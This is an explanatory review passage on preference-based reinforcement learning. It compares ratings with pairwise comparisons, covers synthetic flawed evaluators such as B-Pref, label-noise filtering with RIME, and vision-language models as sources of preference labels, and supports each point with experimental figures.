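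Comparing was faster than rating when measured by the number of clips judged. Participants made 8.7 comparisons a minute, which covered 17.4 clips, but rated only 14.03 clips a minute. They gave more answers per minute by rating, and because there were only two rating levels, each answer carried at most one bit under either method. White and colleagues did not measure how consistently people rated, and they list inconsistency and fatigue among the open problems. On one task, an agent trained on one participant's ratings failed badly, and the researchers suspect that some participants misunderstood the task. They also report results for the three best participants per task, where ratings clearly outperformed comparisons, but this selection makes those results weaker evidence than the unselected ones.

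People use rating scales very differently. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026), eight people each rated 100 segments for one or two simulated robots, using as many levels as they liked. They used between 4 and 12 levels and often gave different ratings to segments with similar true returns. To allow for this, the method uses only the order of the levels. It draws one segment from each level, ranks the segments by predicted return, and penalises the squared difference between each segment's predicted rank and its rating. Agents trained this way on the participants' ratings learned significantly faster and reached higher returns than agents trained with White and colleagues' method, which pushes the predicted returns of all segments at one level towards the same value.

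Ratings used this way produce comparisons quickly. If someone sorts 100 clips evenly into five levels, the result is 4,000 pairs in which one clip is rated above the other. But the crowd experiments suggest that these indirect comparisons contain more errors than direct ones. Kharyal and colleagues did not ask their participants for direct comparisons, so their study can't show which method produces a better agent for the same hour of work.

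### What evaluators believe about the agent

An evaluator's answer can also depend on what they expect the agent to do next. Suppose a clip ends as a self-driving car pulls out to overtake. An evaluator who thinks the car can finish the manoeuvre may approve, while one who expects a crash will not, even though both want the same thing.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) tested whether people's beliefs about an agent's capabilities affect their preferences. Participants compared 15 pairs of videos from a driving simulator, after instructions that gave some groups particular beliefs about what the agent could do. The researchers conclude that people's preferences can, in theory, be brought closer in line with the agent's actual capabilities. They collected answers from 259 people but kept only 138, 46 in each of three groups, after removing those who failed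 to recognise plainly good driving in a test question. A project that pays a similar crowd for answers may therefore have to discard many of them.

Another remedy is to teach people to answer the way the algorithm assumes they do. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers taught people to judge segments either by summed reward or by regret, which measures how far each choice falls short of the best one. Both lessons significantly changed people's answers in the setting where they were taught. In a new setting, people still followed the summed-reward rule but not the regret rule. The researchers suspect that learning two settings and a demanding rule tired people. In Knox and colleagues' delivery game, regret describes untrained people's answers better than summed reward does, so the more realistic model seems harder to teach.

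Better queries may make comparisons easier without any need to train people. Participants in *CRED* (2026), who answered six queries per task, found the queries from its selection method easier to judge and less mentally demanding than those from the other methods. The researchers judged the learned rewards against a known correct one and suggest that a few outlying results came from people who ignored the instructions. This design cannot distinguish inattention from unusual preferences.

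### Synthetic evaluators with human flaws

Studies with people are slow, and most researchers avoid them. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) notes that most preference research in robotics still computes preferences from a known reward instead of asking people, because people cost too much. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of algorithms from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half on anyone but themselves.

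Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, tried to make the synthetic evaluators more realistic. Their benchmark includes a perfect evaluator, which always picks the segment with the higher total reward, and five flawed ones:

| Evaluator | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Noisy | At random, with Bradley–Terry probabilities |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer in 10% of queries |
| Short-sighted | Counts a step k places before the end of the clip at 0.9ᵏ of its value |
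| Undecided | Declares a tie when the two totals are close |
| Skipping | Gives no answer when both segments are poor |

In a clip of 50 steps, the short-sighted evaluator gives about 65% of its total weight to the last ten. The undecided evaluator's test for "close" and the skipping evaluator's test for "poor" both use a threshold of one tenth of the current agent's average total reward in a clip of that length, so the threshold rises as the agent improves.

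Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' system on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. Wrong answers harmed learning the most. Both algorithms learned fairly efficiently from the perfect, undecided and skipping evaluators but often did poorly with the mistaken and noisy ones. On the harder walking task, with a four-legged robot, ties and skipped queries led to better results than perfect answers. One possible reason is that a perfect evaluator picks a winner however small the difference, so a tiny advantage counts as much as a large one in the loss. The researchers draw no conclusion about the short-sighted evaluator.

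They also tried to correct for the mistaken evaluator by training the reward model as if each answer had a 95% chance of being right, but this helped very little. Like Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers, the correction assumes a 5% error rate, which is half the mistaken evaluator's rate of 10%.

These tests measure how well an algorithm withstands the errors that the tests' designers thought of. Lee and colleagues introduced one flaw at a time, although their program can combine several, and they acknowledge that no single flaw may match real behaviour. The settings are also assumptions. An error rate of 10% is plausible, since Ibarz and colleagues' evaluators got 5% to 10% of their answers wrong, but nobody measured how short-sighted people are before setting the weight for short-sightedness to 0.9.

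A more basic limit of simulated evaluators is that the same reward produces their answers and scores the agent. A program can misreport this reward, but its answers can't reflect a different goal, as those of the volunteers who disliked clumsy movements apparently did. It also doesn't watch video, so camera angles can't mislead it, and it doesn't get tired or change its standards after seeing what the agent can do. An algorithm that fails with simulated evaluators will probably fail with people, but success with them is much weaker evidence that it will work with people.

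### Errors that depend on the behaviour

The mistaken evaluator is equally likely to err on every pair, whereas people err more when two options are close, as in the experiment with tilted bars. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) studies errors whose probability depends on features of the behaviour. In one version, the evaluator errs on pairs of similar trajectories. In another, it errs when the robot's motors work much harder in one trajectory than in the other, on the theory that jerky movements confuse people. In a third, it errs on pairs that the current reward model scores nearly equally. Hybrid versions combine two criteria.

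RIME, a 2024 method by Jie Cheng and colleagues, filters out wrong answers by comparing each answer with the reward model's prediction. It keeps answers that fit the prediction and reverses those that contradict it strongly enough. Suppose the model gives the first of two segments a 95% chance of being preferred. If the evaluator chooses the second, the loss is −ln 0.05 = 3.0, compared with 0.05 for the expected answer. If the model gives the first segment only a 55% chance, the loss is 0.80 for a wrong answer and 0.60 for a right one, so a filter can hardly distinguish them. Random errors often fall on obvious pairs, where the filter can catch them, but it misses errors on close pairs.

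The table shows the average final return of agents trained with RIME on three simulated robots when 10% or 30% of the answers were wrong. Higher returns are better.

| Where the errors fall | Walker, 10% | Walker, 30% | HalfCheetah, 10% | HalfCheetah, 30% | Quadruped, 10% | Quadruped, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any pair | 848 | 363 | 652 | 473 | 575 | 313 |
| Similar trajectories | 777 | 517 | 585 | 381 | 443 | 214 |
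| Very different motor effort | 905 | 625 | 642 | 440 | 568 | 216 |
| Nearly equal predicted scores | 918 | 498 | 550 | 182 | 460 | 195 |
| Similar and nearly equal | 762 | 369 | 562 | 295 | 326 | 156 |

Li and colleagues report that at a 10% error rate, feature-dependent errors were harder to handle than random ones in 83% of cases. This figure counts every difference between averages, even one as small as 642 against 652. Each average comes from five runs, and results varied widely between runs. The standard deviation for Quadruped with 10% random errors was 270. The pattern is fairly convincing for HalfCheetah and Quadruped, but on Walker, most kinds of feature-dependent error did less harm than random errors at a 30% error rate.

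Undetected errors may not always be the most harmful. In another test, the errors were placed where RIME's filter was least likely to catch them. On Walker, agents did better with these errors than with random ones at every error rate from 10% to 40%. An answer that passes the filter is close to what the reward model already predicts, so it may change the model less. A wrong answer about two nearly equal attempts does little harm if either would have been a good example.

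The researchers also compared RIME with three methods that have no filter: PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE. They stress that RIME failed to come first in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. If all four methods were equally good, each would fail to come first 75% of the time, so RIME did badly on HalfCheetah and somewhat better than average on the other two. SURF, which uses its own reward model to label extra pairs, often did worst, perhaps because it multiplied the evaluator's mistakes.

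No people took part in this study, so it doesn't show which of these patterns human errors follow. Li and colleagues leave that to future user studies. They mention one other remedy, TREND, in which three reward models select trustworthy answers for one another. It tolerated error rates of up to 40% but needed demonstrations. Li and colleagues could not test it on feature-dependent errors because its code was not public.

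### When a filter removes a minority

Filters of this kind can also treat disagreement between evaluators as error. If 80% of evaluators want a delivery robot to hurry and 20% want it to keep its distance, a reward model trained on all the answers will mostly predict the majority's choice. The minority's answers then contradict the prediction, as mistakes do, so a filter may discard or reverse them.

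*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) learns several representative rewards from users with different tastes. To test whether the method can distinguish those tastes from noise, the researchers gave each simulated user a set of weights for different qualities of a movement, then applied B-Pref's flaws, which altered 16% or 28% of the answers. Each simulated user had a fixed and consistent taste, which real people may not have, so the test shows that the method can separate disagreement from error under favourable conditions.

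### Vision-language models as evaluators

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, can supply comparisons with much less human effort. Many researchers follow RL-VLM-F, a method from 2024. The model receives a description of the task and two images from the agent's attempts, writes an analysis, and then chooses which image shows more progress. The method trains a reward model on these choices as if a person had made them. Because it compares single images, the choices can't reflect speed, smoothness or anything else that only shows in motion.

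A vision-language model can also rank several images at once. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, had GPT-5.6 Luna rank three, four or five images per query. They fitted a reward model with the *Plackett–Luce* formula, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to lists by treating a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining option. If three images have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is

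e²/(e² + e¹ + e⁰) · e¹/(e¹ + e⁰) = 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.49.

The baseline splits each ranking into pairs and uses the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The table shows average success rates on three simulated robot-arm tasks, with five runs per method and four image groups per round of training.

| Source of the reward | Open drawer | Close door | Press button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, one query each | 89% | 39% | 38% |
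| Pairs with written analysis (RL-VLM-F) | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| Lists of 3 | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Lists of 4 | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Lists of 5 | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Lists of 3, split into pairs | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| Lists of 4, split into pairs | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| Lists of 5, split into pairs | 89% | 47% | 7% |
| True reward | 86% | 100% | 88% |

Katkuri and colleagues emphasise that at least one list length was competitive on every task, but the best length varied between tasks, and a user with a new task would not know it in advance. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no significant difference between the two ways of learning from lists. Four lists of five images imply 40 comparisons, ten times as many as four pairs, yet the lists brought no clear gain. This would be expected if the model tends to repeat the same mistakes, but a moderate improvement could easily go undetected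 with five runs per method.

On the door and button tasks, every method that used a vision-language model fell far short of the true reward, even though the researchers had made the images easy to judge. They chose tasks with a visible result, moved the camera closer to the object and made the robot transparent so that it could not block the view. Making the robot transparent is possible only in a simulator. The models they tried struggled particularly with grasping.

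### Agreement with the true reward

Li and colleagues measured how often answers from three sizes of another vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, contradicted the true reward. Random answers would do so half the time.

| Task | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 45.8% | 7.0% | 0.8% |
| Pushing a football into a goal with a robot arm | 46.3% | 35.6% | 29.6% |

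On the pole task, an agent trained on the smallest model's answers still learned fairly well, with a return of −201, while one trained on answers with the same rate of random errors ended at −2,237. The smallest model made most of its mistakes on pairs of similar images, where mistakes did little harm. The 32-billion-parameter model's answers led to a worse return than random errors did (−158 against −22), but the larger models had only one run each. No agent trained on any model's answers learned to score a goal. In some images the goal hid most of the ball, which might have misled a person as well.

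*Preference VLM* (2025) found that a vision-language model's unadjusted answers were too noisy to train on, and that filtering them by their fit with the reward model made the results worse, which supports Li and colleagues' concern about filters. It instead adapts the vision-language model with a small number of human answers and refers the most informative queries to people. On similar new tasks, the adapted model reduced the need for further human answers by 75%.

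*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) recommends using mean absolute error as the loss when answers are noisy. An answer that the reward model gives a probability of 0.0001 adds 9.2 to the usual cross-entropy loss but less than 1 to this one, so a few wrong answers can't dominate training. Because the method uses the answers only for potential-based shaping, wrong ones may slow the agent down but can't change its goal. This only works if a separate reward already defines the task.

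### Whose preferences the agent learns

A low error rate against the true reward doesn't show that a vision-language model's answers match people's. The volunteers who preferred less clumsy movements contradicted the true reward, and the answers of a model trained on human writing and images might match either theirs or the reward. To find out, researchers would have to collect people's answers to the same queries, which is the work the model is supposed to save.

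When a vision-language model gives the answers, whoever writes the task description largely sets the goal. In their prompts, Katkuri and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Luna to look at how far the drawer was open, the angle of the door and how far the button was pressed. Those three quantities are almost a reward function, and a simulator can measure them directly. A prompt is most useful where people can name a quality but not measure it, such as how neatly a shirt is folded. The model's interpretation of "neatly" then comes from its training data and its developer's choices rather than from the preferences of the person who will wear the shirt.
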